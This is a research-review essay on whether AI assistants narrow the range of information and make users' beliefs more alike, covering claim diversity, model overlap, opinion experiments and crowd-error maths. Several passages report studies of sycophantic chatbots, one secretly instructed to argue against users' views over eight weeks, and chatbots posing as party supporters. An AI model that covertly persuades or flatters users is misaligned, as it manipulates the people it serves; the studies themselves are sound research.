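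A score also depends on how much text the researchers collected. If many claims have turned up only once, there are probably many more that haven't turned up yet. Wright and colleagues used this to estimate how much of each model's range of claims they had captured, then cut the fuller samples down to match the least complete one. For comparison, they took up to 40 Google results on each topic. Those pages captured a much smaller share of what the web contains than the samples did of each model's range, so the score for search is a minimum.

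| Where the claims came from | Average score |
|---|---|
| Models answering from their weights alone | about 940 |
| The same models with passages from web pages | about 1,600 |
| GPT-5, the most varied model | 2,621 |
| Google results | at least 3,110 |

Search was therefore at least 18.7 percent more diverse than the best model. (The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) turns this into GPT-5 being 18.7 percent less varied than Google, but measured from Google's score the gap is 15.7 percent.)

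Newer models were more varied than older ones in every family except Qwen, which is evidence against the idea that each generation offers less variety than the last. The study includes no model newer than GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, so the gap with search may have narrowed since. It also leaves out Claude, Gemini and Grok.

Retrieval, which lets a model look up documents and base its answer on them, accounts for the difference between the first two rows of the table. Larger models were less varied than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more of their training text and so repeat the same well-learned claims. But small models also make more mistakes, and the score counts false claims as well as true ones, so some of their extra variety may be error, as may some of the variety on the web.

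These scores measure collective diversity rather than the range of information one reader sees. Few people read 40 web pages about the Falklands War, and someone who opens only the top result may well learn less than someone who reads an assistant's summary.

For eight countries, Wright and colleagues also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims matched the English articles significantly better for five countries and the local-language articles significantly better for none. All the questions were in English, so the result doesn't show what a Russian speaker asking in Russian would get. Retrieval added more variety on topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China than on the others, where the researchers' American searches had turned up less varied pages.

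### How alike rival models are

None of this measures overlap between models. Two models could each have a narrow range and still disagree about everything.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, directly compared models' answers to 100 open-ended requests from real users' chatbot logs, such as writing a motto or a product description. They collected 50 answers to each request from every model, converted each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and scored pairs of answers with the similarity formula that Thompson and Hanley applied to word counts. A score of 1 means the numbers in the two lists are in the same proportions.

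The average similarity between one model's repeated answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. The averages between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some of the overlap was word for word. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a line of iPhone cases. Two of Alibaba's models produced an identical motto for a self-help page, though a match between models from the same company is less surprising.

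These scores look high partly because Jiang and colleagues compared them only with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2. Any two sensible answers to the same request will resemble each other more than that. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of answers to the same request typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 even when their ideas differed, such as comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief. The lowest averages between models are therefore about what one would expect if their answers contained different ideas.

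Some of the effect remains after this correction. Between 20 and 32 percent of the different-idea pairs scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified those pairs. Among Jiang and colleagues' pairs, 61.2 percent scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to make answers more varied. But both answers in each of those pairs came from the same model, so they are better evidence that a model repeats itself than that rival models repeat one another.

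Reading the answers for content gives a clearer result. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5 percent of the answers compared it to a river. Among the original study's models, the figure was 90.2 percent. Among answers that settled on one metaphor, the newer models' effective number of metaphors was 1.86, calculated with Wright and colleagues' formula. Models from different companies did give similar answers, though time was one of the least varied of the 12 subjects tested.

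Nobody knows whether people would give more varied metaphors. Comparing time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus, and Schaeffer and colleagues note that the models may just be reflecting human habit. They ran a small pilot to collect metaphors from people online, but dropped it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

### Which answers drop out

A similarity score also doesn't show what the answers leave out. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) looked for omissions by asking eight model families for solutions to climate change. They compared the answers from before and after the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and sorted the solutions into 48 topics.

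The odds that an answer mentioned renewable energy were about 45 times as high in the large finished models as in the smaller untuned ones. The increase in frequency is smaller than the increase in odds. If an untuned model mentioned renewables in 10 percent of its answers, multiplying the odds by 45 would raise that to about 83 percent. Alternative economic systems, social and political approaches, and nuclear energy all became rarer after tuning.

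Peter and colleagues also tested low-cost commercial models, including versions of Claude, GPT-5 and Grok. Their answers included nuclear power and carbon pricing more often than the older models' answers did, but almost never included alternative economic systems. So the neglected topics can change from one generation of models to the next.

A preference for technology or for cautious policies doesn't fully explain the pattern. In answers about poverty and homelessness, tuning made universal basic income and retraining more common, and reforms of pensions and landlordship less common.

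Omissions like these could amount to agenda-setting, but the test probably exaggerates how much ordinary users would miss. Its prompts typically asked for the best or most promising "concrete" solution in one sentence, so an answer had to leave out nearly everything, and asking for something concrete favours solar panels over a new economic system. Someone who asked for a page on the options might get several of the missing ones. Telling the commercial models to brainstorm first restored some of the variety, though the neglected political and economic topics stayed rare.

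The untuned models aren't a standard of good advice either. Tuning removes irrelevant and harmful material as well as unusual ideas, and Peter and colleagues accept that some exclusions are desirable. Their results show which topics became less common, but not whether each one deserved more attention.

### Why rival models resemble one another

Companies train their models on much the same public text, so claims that are common on the web are common in all the models. This probably also explains why the models in Wright and colleagues' study leaned toward English Wikipedia. But shared text can't be the whole explanation, because Peter and colleagues found that models became less varied after companies finished training them to predict text.

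The later tuning is the best-supported cause. Across the eight families, it tended to promote and suppress the same topics, which would make rival models more alike as well as making each one narrower. Jiang and colleagues suggest how this might happen. They collected 25 people's ratings of each answer and found many pairs of answers that people liked about equally. Automatic scoring systems matched human opinion less well on these pairs, and could rate one answer above another that people liked just as much. As with flattery, training can magnify a small scoring advantage, so a model might write one of two equally popular mottos nearly every time. If rival companies' scoring systems favor the same motto, their models will all write that one.

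Developers also train some models on text that other models generated, and chatbot text on the public web can end up in any developer's training data. Jiang and colleagues mention this, along with shared sources of data, as a possible reason for the overlaps they found. They say the exact causes are unclear because companies keep the details of their training private.

Looking up web pages can widen the range of claims a model makes, but it can also lead quite different models to the same wrong answer if they use the same pages. In October 2026 a polling firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had made up its data. Several well-known poll aggregators, including that of the New York Times, had already picked up its numbers, and Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) reports that the numbers had also appeared in AI services' answers about 15 election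 races. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, tested six chatbots with addresses in every American county and found that the chatbots' mistakes often came from websites that seemed to be partly AI-written.

### Where assistants differ

Much of the evidence that assistants give similar responses comes from requests with many acceptable answers. They differ much more when they have to make a judgment or get a fact right.

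Buyl and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked popular models to describe well-known political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. How favourably a model described these figures depended partly on who had made it, and could change with the language of the question. American models differed over progressive values, while some Chinese models had an international focus and others a domestic one. These models are now old, but the result fits Burn-Murdoch's more recent finding that Grok leaned to the right of its rivals.

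Assistants also differ in how often they are wrong. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven AI services common voter questions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that in an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The nonprofit said it got comparable results through the ordinary website.

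Error rates this far apart mean that many of the answers must have differed. Suppose Claude gets 10 of 30 questions wrong and ChatGPT gets 3 of the same 30 wrong. Even if Claude also misses all three questions that ChatGPT misses, only one assistant is right on seven questions. If none of their mistakes overlap, only one is right on 13. The published rates don't show how much the mistakes overlapped, so they can't establish whether the errors are correlated. They do show that a voter could often have caught one assistant's mistake by asking another.

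The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that in a separate test of four chatbots by Forum AI, nearly 36 percent of answers about elections contained a factual error, and Grok's rate was nearly 52 percent. The questions differed from Gardner's, so the figures aren't comparable, but the error rate again depended a lot on the chatbot.

The most direct comparison of two assistants in everyday use comes from *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), an earlier version of the fact-checking research described above. It examined posts on X that both Grok and Perplexity had rated. The two assistants agreed on 52.6 percent of them. On 13.6 percent, one rated the claim true and the other false, and on the remaining third the difference was smaller. They agreed less often than the human fact-checkers did (64.0 percent), though that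 figure comes from a separate sample of posts. Since users chose which posts to ask about, they may have picked unusually doubtful ones, and the assistants would probably agree more often about settled facts.

People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. So when the two assistants disagree, supporters of the two parties will tend to get different verdicts.

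The company Lenz also found limited agreement when it studied how five models judged the same 997 claims. The models failed to reach a consensus on 63 percent of the claims, and on 23 percent the two furthest-apart verdicts differed by at least two categories. They were unanimous about half the time when the verdict was clear-cut, but only about a tenth of the time when it was somewhere in between. They rated their confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10 in 76 percent of answers, so someone who asks only one model gets little warning that another would have answered differently.

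These results are compatible with the evidence that assistants give similar answers. Rival models could raise much the same considerations, because they learned from similar text, but still weigh them differently when a claim is partly true. A population that relied on several assistants would then get a range of verdicts on disputed claims, but might rarely hear about a policy that all of them tend to leave out.

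Personalization could add to the differences. To help him choose candidates in a local school board election, David Rand, who worked on the study of X, gave an AI tool a video of their debate and asked who best matched his values. He was happy with the result, but told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI tends to mirror users' biases and describe candidates from the voter's own point of view. Two neighbours could therefore get different accounts of the same candidate from the same model. Wright and colleagues varied the wording of their requests, as did Peter and colleagues, but neither team told the models anything about the person asking, so their results describe assistants that have no information about the user.

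## Do assistants make their users' beliefs more alike?

Rival assistants often raise the same considerations, but this doesn't show that their users come to agree more. To test that, researchers have to measure how spread out people's beliefs are before and after they use an assistant, and compare the change with the change among similar people who didn't discuss the subject with one. Few studies have done this, and the results of the two best seem at first to conflict.

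### Ten minutes on public policy

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested real people, whereas the Financial Times analysis described earlier simulated them. The study asked 4,088 Americans to rate policy proposals from 0 to 10, talk with an AI model, and rate the same proposals again. The 65 proposals covered 12 topics, including taxes, voting, energy and how chatbots should behave, and each person got one topic. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. The rest, the control group, talked to one of these models about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

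The proposals came from four "deliberative polls" that a Stanford University laboratory ran between 2019 and 2023. The organisers of a deliberative poll survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing material. The citizens discuss the proposals in small groups, question experts who disagree, and answer the survey again. Hewitt and colleagues treat the resulting change of opinion as a standard for good influence, because people can accept the procedure as fair without agreeing on what the participants should conclude.

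About 44 percent of those who discussed policy with a model said it had changed their views. Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations, but not in the control group. The shifts were similar whichever model people talked to. But only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the experiment could have missed moderate differences between models.

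People's opinions didn't become more alike, though. Their standard deviation rose by 0.11 on the political proposals and by 0.10 on the proposals about chatbots, whereas the deliberative polls had reduced it by 0.13. The polls had also narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points. After the AI conversations, this gap was 0.03 points wider, which could easily be due to chance.

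This is a common shift without convergence. To see how the spread can grow while the average moves in a predictable direction, let *x* be a person's first answer and *c* the change in it. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is then

variance(*x* + *c*) = variance(*x*) + variance(*c*) + 2 × covariance(*x*, *c*)

The covariance is negative if people who start high tend to move down and people who start low tend to move up. If everyone moves by the same amount, the last two terms are zero and the spread stays the same. In practice, a conversation changes people's opinions by different amounts, which makes variance(*c*) positive and increases the spread. Opinions converge only if the covariance is negative enough to outweigh this. Answers to the political proposals moved by nearly a point on average, counting moves in either direction, so the changes could have varied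 a lot from person to person.

The increase in spread was unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01), but it wasn't clearly larger than the change in the control group (p = 0.07). Part of it may have come from people answering the same questions twice. This is weak evidence that AI models make people's views less alike, but fairly good evidence that one conversation doesn't make their views on policy more alike.

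Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that sycophancy may explain why the deliberative polls brought people's views closer together and the models didn't. Another possible reason is that people in a deliberative poll hear one another's arguments, whereas each person talking to a model has a private conversation that follows their own questions.

A ten-minute conversation also can't show the effects of regular use. The participants gave their second answers straight after talking, so we don't know how long the changes lasted. Over hundreds of conversations, the uneven changes might partly cancel out while a small, consistent pull toward the model's position added up. Nor can a single conversation test the fear that regular users will stop consulting other sources.

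### People who lean in opposite directions

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) did find convergence, using a different measure. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each, drawn from a set of 30. For example, participants chose how much money to share with a stranger, predicted the stock market, or said whether they would support a policy that raised incomes but caused inflation. After reading about a decision, participants said which way they were leaning. They then either chose straight away or first talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes.

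One version of the chatbot behaved much like ChatGPT, and the other had instructions to make people feel confident in the way they were leaning. The table shows the gap, in standard deviations, between the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions.

| Before the final choice | Share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the person's leaning | Gap between the two sides |
|---|---|---|
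| No conversation | – | 1.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.81 |
| More flattering chatbot | 77% | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot favoured whatever the person was already inclined to do, yet it narrowed the gap by about a fifth. The more flattering one narrowed it by only 3 percent, which could be chance. This fits the earlier rule that adapting answers to each user weakens convergence without reversing it. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82 percent had expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

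Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, and the ordinary chatbot was more sycophantic than nearly three-quarters of them, so it wasn't unusually blunt. On problems with a correct answer, it made people's choices somewhat more accurate, which means people were partly converging on the truth.

These results need not contradict DeliberationBench, because the gap between two groups can narrow while the overall spread grows. Suppose two people who lean one way start at 2 and 4 on a ten-point scale, and two who lean the other way start at 6 and 8. The groups average 3 and 7, and the standard deviation across all four people is about 2.2. After talking to a chatbot, the first pair are at 1 and 6 and the second pair are at 5 and 8. The groups now average 3.5 and 6.5, so the gap has shrunk from 4 to 3, but the standard deviation has risen to about 2.5.

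The subject probably matters too. Many people have long-held positions on taxes or fossil fuels, but few have one on how to split a small sum with a stranger. If reference works have the most influence where people haven't yet taken sides, assistants are likely to make users' views more alike on questions like splitting money than on taxes or fossil fuels.

### Learning the same facts

Assistants could also make beliefs more alike by teaching everyone the same facts. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* describes a British study in which 1,147 people rated how much they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They then researched two of these subjects with either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) and rated the statements again.

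Researching a subject made people believe true statements more and false ones less. The effect was 0.26 in the researchers' statistical model, and using a chatbot instead of a search engine changed it by only 0.02 (plausible range −0.09 to 0.13). According to the UK AI Security Institute, where most of the researchers worked, this held for all four subjects. Chatbot users finished 6 to 10 percent faster. In a second trial, with 1,711 people, instructing GPT-4o to flatter or persuade users did not detectably change what they learned.

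Researching with either tool also moved people's opinions toward progressive positions and away from conservative ones, by about the same amount. An experiment without a search group could easily have led readers to attribute that shift to AI. DeliberationBench has this weakness, since its control group talked about travel and didn't look anything up.

American experiments have given broadly similar results. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey found that people who asked ChatGPT about crime rates or vaccine safety learned more than people with no help, but about as much as people who used Google. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some Californian voters a chatbot that drew on the official guide to the state's November 2024 ballot measures, and gave others a digital version of the guide. The chatbot's users answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident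 than the guide's readers.

If assistants and search engines teach people equally well, replacing one with the other should do little to change how much people's factual beliefs vary. But all these results concern averages, which can improve whether or not people's beliefs become more alike. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports that people agreed with an AI more when checking facts than when judging opinions, and that their answers to factual questions then clustered toward the extremes of the scale. This makes beliefs more alike if the answers cluster at the same end, and less alike if they split between the two.

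### Eight weeks with one chatbot

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied everyday use by building a chatbot and paying registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into two groups. For the next eight weeks, one group used a version that quietly argued against each person's own position on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. The other group used the unmodified chatbot, and at the end a random subset of them had one openly persuasive conversation with it about basic income.

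Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. The covert version had few openings to argue, and brought up basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations. Four in ten people never saw it do so, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested questions to create more openings. More exposure didn't seem to help either. The third of users whose earlier conversations suggested the most openings saw more than twice as many covert arguments as the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. A passing remark in a conversation about household bills probably isn't very persuasive.

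Velez and colleagues' results can be used to estimate convergence, though they weren't studying it. The chatbot pushed supporters of basic income toward opposing it and opponents toward supporting it, so successful persuasion would bring the two sides closer. Covert argument moved opponents by 0.057 standard deviations and supporters by 0.022, narrowing the gap between them by about 0.08. The open conversation moved opponents by 0.22 and supporters by 0.42, narrowing the gap by 0.64. A chatbot can therefore bring opposing sides much closer if it is told to argue with both and people sit through the argument. But ordinary assistants aren't instructed to argue with everyone, and a company that wanted to promote basic income would push both sides the same way.

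In an additional test before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented it favourably to some and gave others a balanced account. People who got the favourable version ended up 0.17 standard deviations more positive about social media, and a difference of 0.10 remained three weeks later. This suggests that a slanted assistant can shift its users' views in the same direction for at least three weeks, provided they discuss the subject with it.

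Everyone in the main experiment used a chatbot for all twelve weeks, so it shows the effect of changing the chatbot's instructions but not the effect of using a chatbot compared with not using one.

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans briefly discuss a political issue with a chatbot that posed as a supporter of one of the parties. People felt warmer toward the other party after a chatbot posing as one of its supporters agreed with them, but their own positions on the issue hardly changed. Most of the effects had disappeared when the researchers surveyed participants again at least four weeks later.

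Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, asked 527 Americans to argue about political issues in two sessions 14 days apart. Among people who argued for their own side, those who argued against an AI moved further toward the other side than those who wrote an essay. The AI opponent made no such difference for people who had to argue against their own side. The user's task in the conversation can therefore matter as much as the presence of an AI.

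No published study seems to have tested whether opinions vary less among people who use an assistant for months than among similar people who don't.

### Forecasters before and after ChatGPT

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) covers a longer period, using data from Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. The site keeps its old forecasts, so researchers can check whether the crowd's forecasts became more like those of AI models after ChatGPT came out.

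Spiro first asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. A model that gave an event a 70 percent chance had an error of 0.7 if the event didn't happen and −0.3 if it did. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. It was 0.78 when Spiro excluded the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

That figure probably exaggerates how much the models' judgment overlaps, because part of each error comes from the event itself. Two forecasters who knew nothing and gave every event a 50 percent chance would have perfectly correlated errors, because both would be off by 0.5 in the same direction on every question. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people, but these come from earlier research, not from the same 568 questions. The models' average errors are clearer evidence of a shared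 bias. All three overestimated how likely events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

Next, Spiro took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. Between late October and the following February, the crowd's forecasts tended to move toward what the models would later say. But the models were often right, so the crowd may just have been following the news. To separate these explanations, Spiro estimated an equation, which with rounded numbers is

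crowd's shift = −0.015 + 0.061 × (outcome − old forecast) + 0.023 × (models' forecast − old forecast)

Suppose the crowd gave an event a 40 percent chance, the models gave it 70 percent, and it happened. Movement toward the truth would then add about 3.7 percentage points to the crowd's forecast, and movement toward the models' forecast would add about 0.7. The second effect could easily be zero (p = 0.36), so movement toward the truth is enough to explain the shift.

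This test was poorly suited to detecting any influence from AI. If the true effect were as large as the estimate, a study of this size would have had only a 23 percent chance of detecting it. Some of the later forecasts were made only two months after ChatGPT's launch, before GPT-4o existed. The Metaculus crowd was also much more accurate than any of the three models, so its members had little reason to defer to them.

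Spiro also reports that the variance of the crowd's forecasts didn't change (p = 0.94). However, each forecast is the median of many people's estimates, so this variance measures how much forecasts differed from question to question. It can't show whether people answering the same question agreed more than before.

Finally, Spiro compared the size of people's and models' errors across five subject areas. Before ChatGPT, the two patterns were much alike (a correlation of 0.87). For instance, both overestimated technological events the most, by about 25 percentage points. Afterwards the resemblance disappeared (−0.28), the opposite of what we would expect if people were picking up the models' errors. But one subject area had only six questions in the later period, and the change could easily be chance (p = 0.92). People can't have copied models that didn't exist yet, so the early resemblance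 suggests that the models may have learned some of their errors from people.

Unlike the study of China's textbooks, this before-and-after comparison has no control group, such as forecasters without access to ChatGPT. Anything else that changed after November 2022, including the kinds of questions Metaculus asked, could have exaggerated or hidden the effect of AI.

### Writing alike and thinking alike

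The strongest evidence that AI makes people more alike comes from what they write. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, August 2026) analysed more than 880,000 texts. After ChatGPT's launch, Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts each became less varied in complexity. Variation among the abstracts was already falling before the launch, and the decline then sped up.

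Because other things could have caused these trends, Sourati and colleagues also had three models polish Reddit posts and abstracts from before ChatGPT. This reduced the variation in complexity by 21 to 50 percent, depending on the model and the type of text. The texts seemed to keep their meaning. When the researchers scored each polished version's similarity in meaning to the original, 87 percent of the scores were above 0.95 out of a maximum of 1.

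Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) describes this as a change of style "without changing the overall meaning". If every text keeps its meaning, the collection should keep its range of opinions, so writing can become more alike while beliefs don't. But Sourati and colleagues compared each text with its polished version and didn't measure the range of opinions across the collection. A similarity score can also stay high when an edit changes only the conclusion, because most of the text is still about the same things.

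There is some evidence that assistants' edits make users' beliefs more alike. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), three models revised 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. The students' own revisions had been small and had gone in different directions, whereas the models made larger changes, mostly toward supporting the cars. One student had concluded that America might not be ready for them. A model asked to correct only the grammar added that the country wouldn't be ready "until we can implement them efficiently".

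Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a chatbot. The share of essays that took no side was 69 percent higher among people who had the chatbot write much of their text than among people without one. This doesn't show that the chatbot made the writers themselves more neutral, and these heavy users had chosen to rely on it, so they may have cared less about the question to begin with. They said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as the other writers.

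An older experiment, *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023), found that essays became more alike when people wrote them with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The added similarity came mainly from the passages the model supplied, and the parts people wrote themselves were as varied as before.

Published writing doesn't always become more uniform, either. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) covers 44 years of papers from a leading conference on how people use computers, and finds that their vocabulary became more varied. Papers from 2021 to 2025 had about a tenth more four-word phrases in common than those from the decade before, but this increase began before authors could have used ChatGPT and had disappeared by 2026. Authors use AI to different degrees and edit its output, which may be why their papers didn't become as uniform as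 the models' own text.

More uniform writing could still mislead people about what others think, since they learn this partly from what others write. Suppose a council asks residents about a new road and receives a hundred polished letters that carefully weigh both sides. It may conclude that the town is undecided, even though half of the letter writers are furious about the road.

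## When a shared source makes a group's judgment worse

A council learns most from a hundred letters about a new road if the residents who wrote them made up their minds separately. One resident may overestimate the traffic and another underestimate it, and these mistakes partly cancel when the council weighs the letters together. If all hundred residents took their traffic figure from the same assistant, any mistake in that figure appears in every letter, and reading more letters won't correct it.

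### Counting independent sources

Two errors are independent if knowing one doesn't help to predict the other. Suppose *n* people estimate the same number, and their errors are independent and have a standard deviation of σ. The error of their average then has a standard deviation of σ/√*n*, so a hundred people who are each off by about 10 are together off by about 1. If every pair of errors has a correlation of *r*, the variance of the average's error is

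σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

With independent errors it would be σ² divided by the number of people. Comparing the two gives the number of independent sources that would do as well as the *n* correlated ones:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Correlation between errors | 3 sources | 10 sources | 1,000 sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
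| 0.77 | 1.18 | 1.26 | 1.30 |

The effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, so even a mild correlation makes most of a large crowd redundant. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) works out such limits for decision-makers who consult several experts. In an example from INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, ten similar experts provide as much information as two or three independent ones. The formula gives that result when the correlation between the experts' errors is about 1/3.

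The bottom row uses the correlation Spiro measured between three language models' forecasting errors. By that measure, asking all three is worth about as much as asking 1.18 independent sources, though the measure probably exaggerates how much the models overlap.

Like the historians who relied on the same faulty census, people can give widely different estimates that are all too high or all too low. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a study of 15 models' forecasts on 254 questions, therefore defines diversity as weakly correlated errors rather than as a wide spread of forecasts.

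### Page's theorem

The social scientist Scott Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, gives an equation that he calls the diversity prediction theorem:

crowd's squared error = average squared error of its members − variance of their guesses

The crowd's error here means the error of its average guess. Suppose three people guess the age of a 50-year-old bridge as 44, 50 and 62. Their average is 52, so the crowd's squared error is 4. The members' squared errors are 36, 0 and 144, which average 60. Their guesses differ from 52 by 8, 2 and 10, and these squared differences average 56. Subtracting 56 from 60 gives the crowd's squared error of 4, as the theorem requires.

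Now suppose all three consult the same guidebook and answer 56. Their average squared error falls from 60 to 36, so the individual guesses are more accurate on average. But the variance of their guesses is now zero, and the crowd's squared error rises from 4 to 36.

Page gives the example of seven experts who predicted the order in which American football teams would pick new players in 2005. The experts' average squared error was 137.3 and the variance of their predictions was 102.9, so the squared error of their averaged prediction was 34.4. The best single expert's squared error was 75. Page concludes that diversity matters "just as much as individual ability".

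A crowd's error can rise even as its guesses become more varied. If the person who guessed 62 had guessed 80, the variance would have risen from 56 to 248, but the crowd's squared error would also have risen, from 4 to 64, because the wild guess adds more to the members' average squared error than to the variance. Romaniega (2023) similarly objects that ability and diversity don't play symmetrical roles in the theorem. The theorem also doesn't give anyone a reason to adopt the average as their own opinion, a complaint made in *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The person who guessed 50 was exactly right and would have done worse by switching to the average of 52.

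### A thousand people and one assistant

Suppose 1,000 people each estimate a number, and their errors are independent with a standard deviation of 10. They can all consult one assistant, which gives everyone the same answer, and its error has a standard deviation of 3. Each person combines the two, giving the assistant's answer a weight of *w* and their own estimate a weight of 1 − *w*. The variance of one person's error is then

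9*w*² + 100(1 − *w*)²

This is lowest when *w* is 100/109, or about 92 percent. In the crowd's average, people's own errors mostly cancel, so their variance of 100 shrinks to 0.1, but the assistant's error doesn't shrink at all:

9*w*² + 0.1(1 − *w*)²

This is lowest when *w* is 0.1/9.1, or about 1 percent.

| Weight on the assistant | Typical error of one person | Typical error of the crowd's average |
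|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 9.9 | 0.31 |
| 50% | 5.2 | 1.51 |
| 92% | 2.9 | 2.75 |
| 100% | 3.0 | 3.00 |

When people use the assistant, they cut their own errors by more than two-thirds but make the error in the crowd's average almost nine times as large. None of them has much reason to stop, because anyone who gave up the assistant would be much less accurate and would barely improve the crowd's average.

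Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, describes a similar conflict in a well-known model. People take turns privately drawing three marbles from a bag, then announce whether they think it holds more red or more blue. If the first person says red, someone who has drawn two blues and a red does best to say red too, because the first person must have drawn at least two reds. But then nobody who draws later learns about the blue marbles.

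The loss in the central example depends on somebody using the crowd's average, as elections, markets and forecasting sites do in different ways. If the 1,000 people are each estimating how long to cook their own dinner, nobody pools the answers, so the assistant helps without causing this loss. It also helps small groups that do pool their answers. With four people, their average would be off by about 5 without the assistant and about 2.8 with it. Groups do better without it only when they have 14 or more members.

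The example also assumes that people's errors are independent, which favors the crowd. In a set of lecture slides, Page splits a crowd's expected squared error into three parts: the square of its members' average bias, the variance of their errors divided by their number, and a term for how much those errors vary together. Adding people shrinks only the second part. Suppose everyone's estimate tends to be 5 too high, and people still give the assistant 92 percent of the weight.

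| | One person alone | One person with the assistant | Crowd alone | Crowd with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared bias | 10.0 | 2.9 | 0.32 | 2.75 |
| People are biased by 5, the assistant isn't | 11.2 | 2.9 | 5.01 | 2.78 |
| People and the assistant are both biased by 5 | 11.2 | 5.8 | 5.01 | 5.71 |

An assistant without people's shared bias nearly halves the crowd's error. With these numbers, it helps the crowd whenever that bias is greater than about 2.7, which is slightly less than the assistant's typical error. An assistant with the same bias makes the crowd slightly less accurate, although it makes each person about twice as accurate. Users who compare the assistant with their own unaided guesses would therefore have good reason to be pleased with it.

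Models trained on human writing may well pick up human biases, as Spiro's forecasting data suggested, but they don't pick up all of them. *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025) compares people with language models on a task involving news headlines. Every model was more accurate than the average person but also showed some human-like bias, especially on headlines about ethnic groups. However, the way a question was framed affected the models less than it affected people, and it didn't affect six of the models at all. So the same assistant might correct a group's mistakes on one kind of question and reinforce them on another.

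Help from AI can even make people's errors less alike. *Tool and Trainer* (2025) reports an experiment in which people diagnosed cancer cases. The researchers compared the accuracy of each group's majority verdict with the accuracy it would have had if its members' errors had been independent. All the figures come from cases 16 to 30, which everyone diagnosed without AI.

| Earlier help from AI | Average individual accuracy | Accuracy of the group's verdict | Accuracy if errors were independent |
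|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 82.1% | 87.4% |
| On cases 1 to 15 | 87.7% | 93.2% | 95.8% |
| During a training phase | 82.4% | 86.1% | 91.9% |

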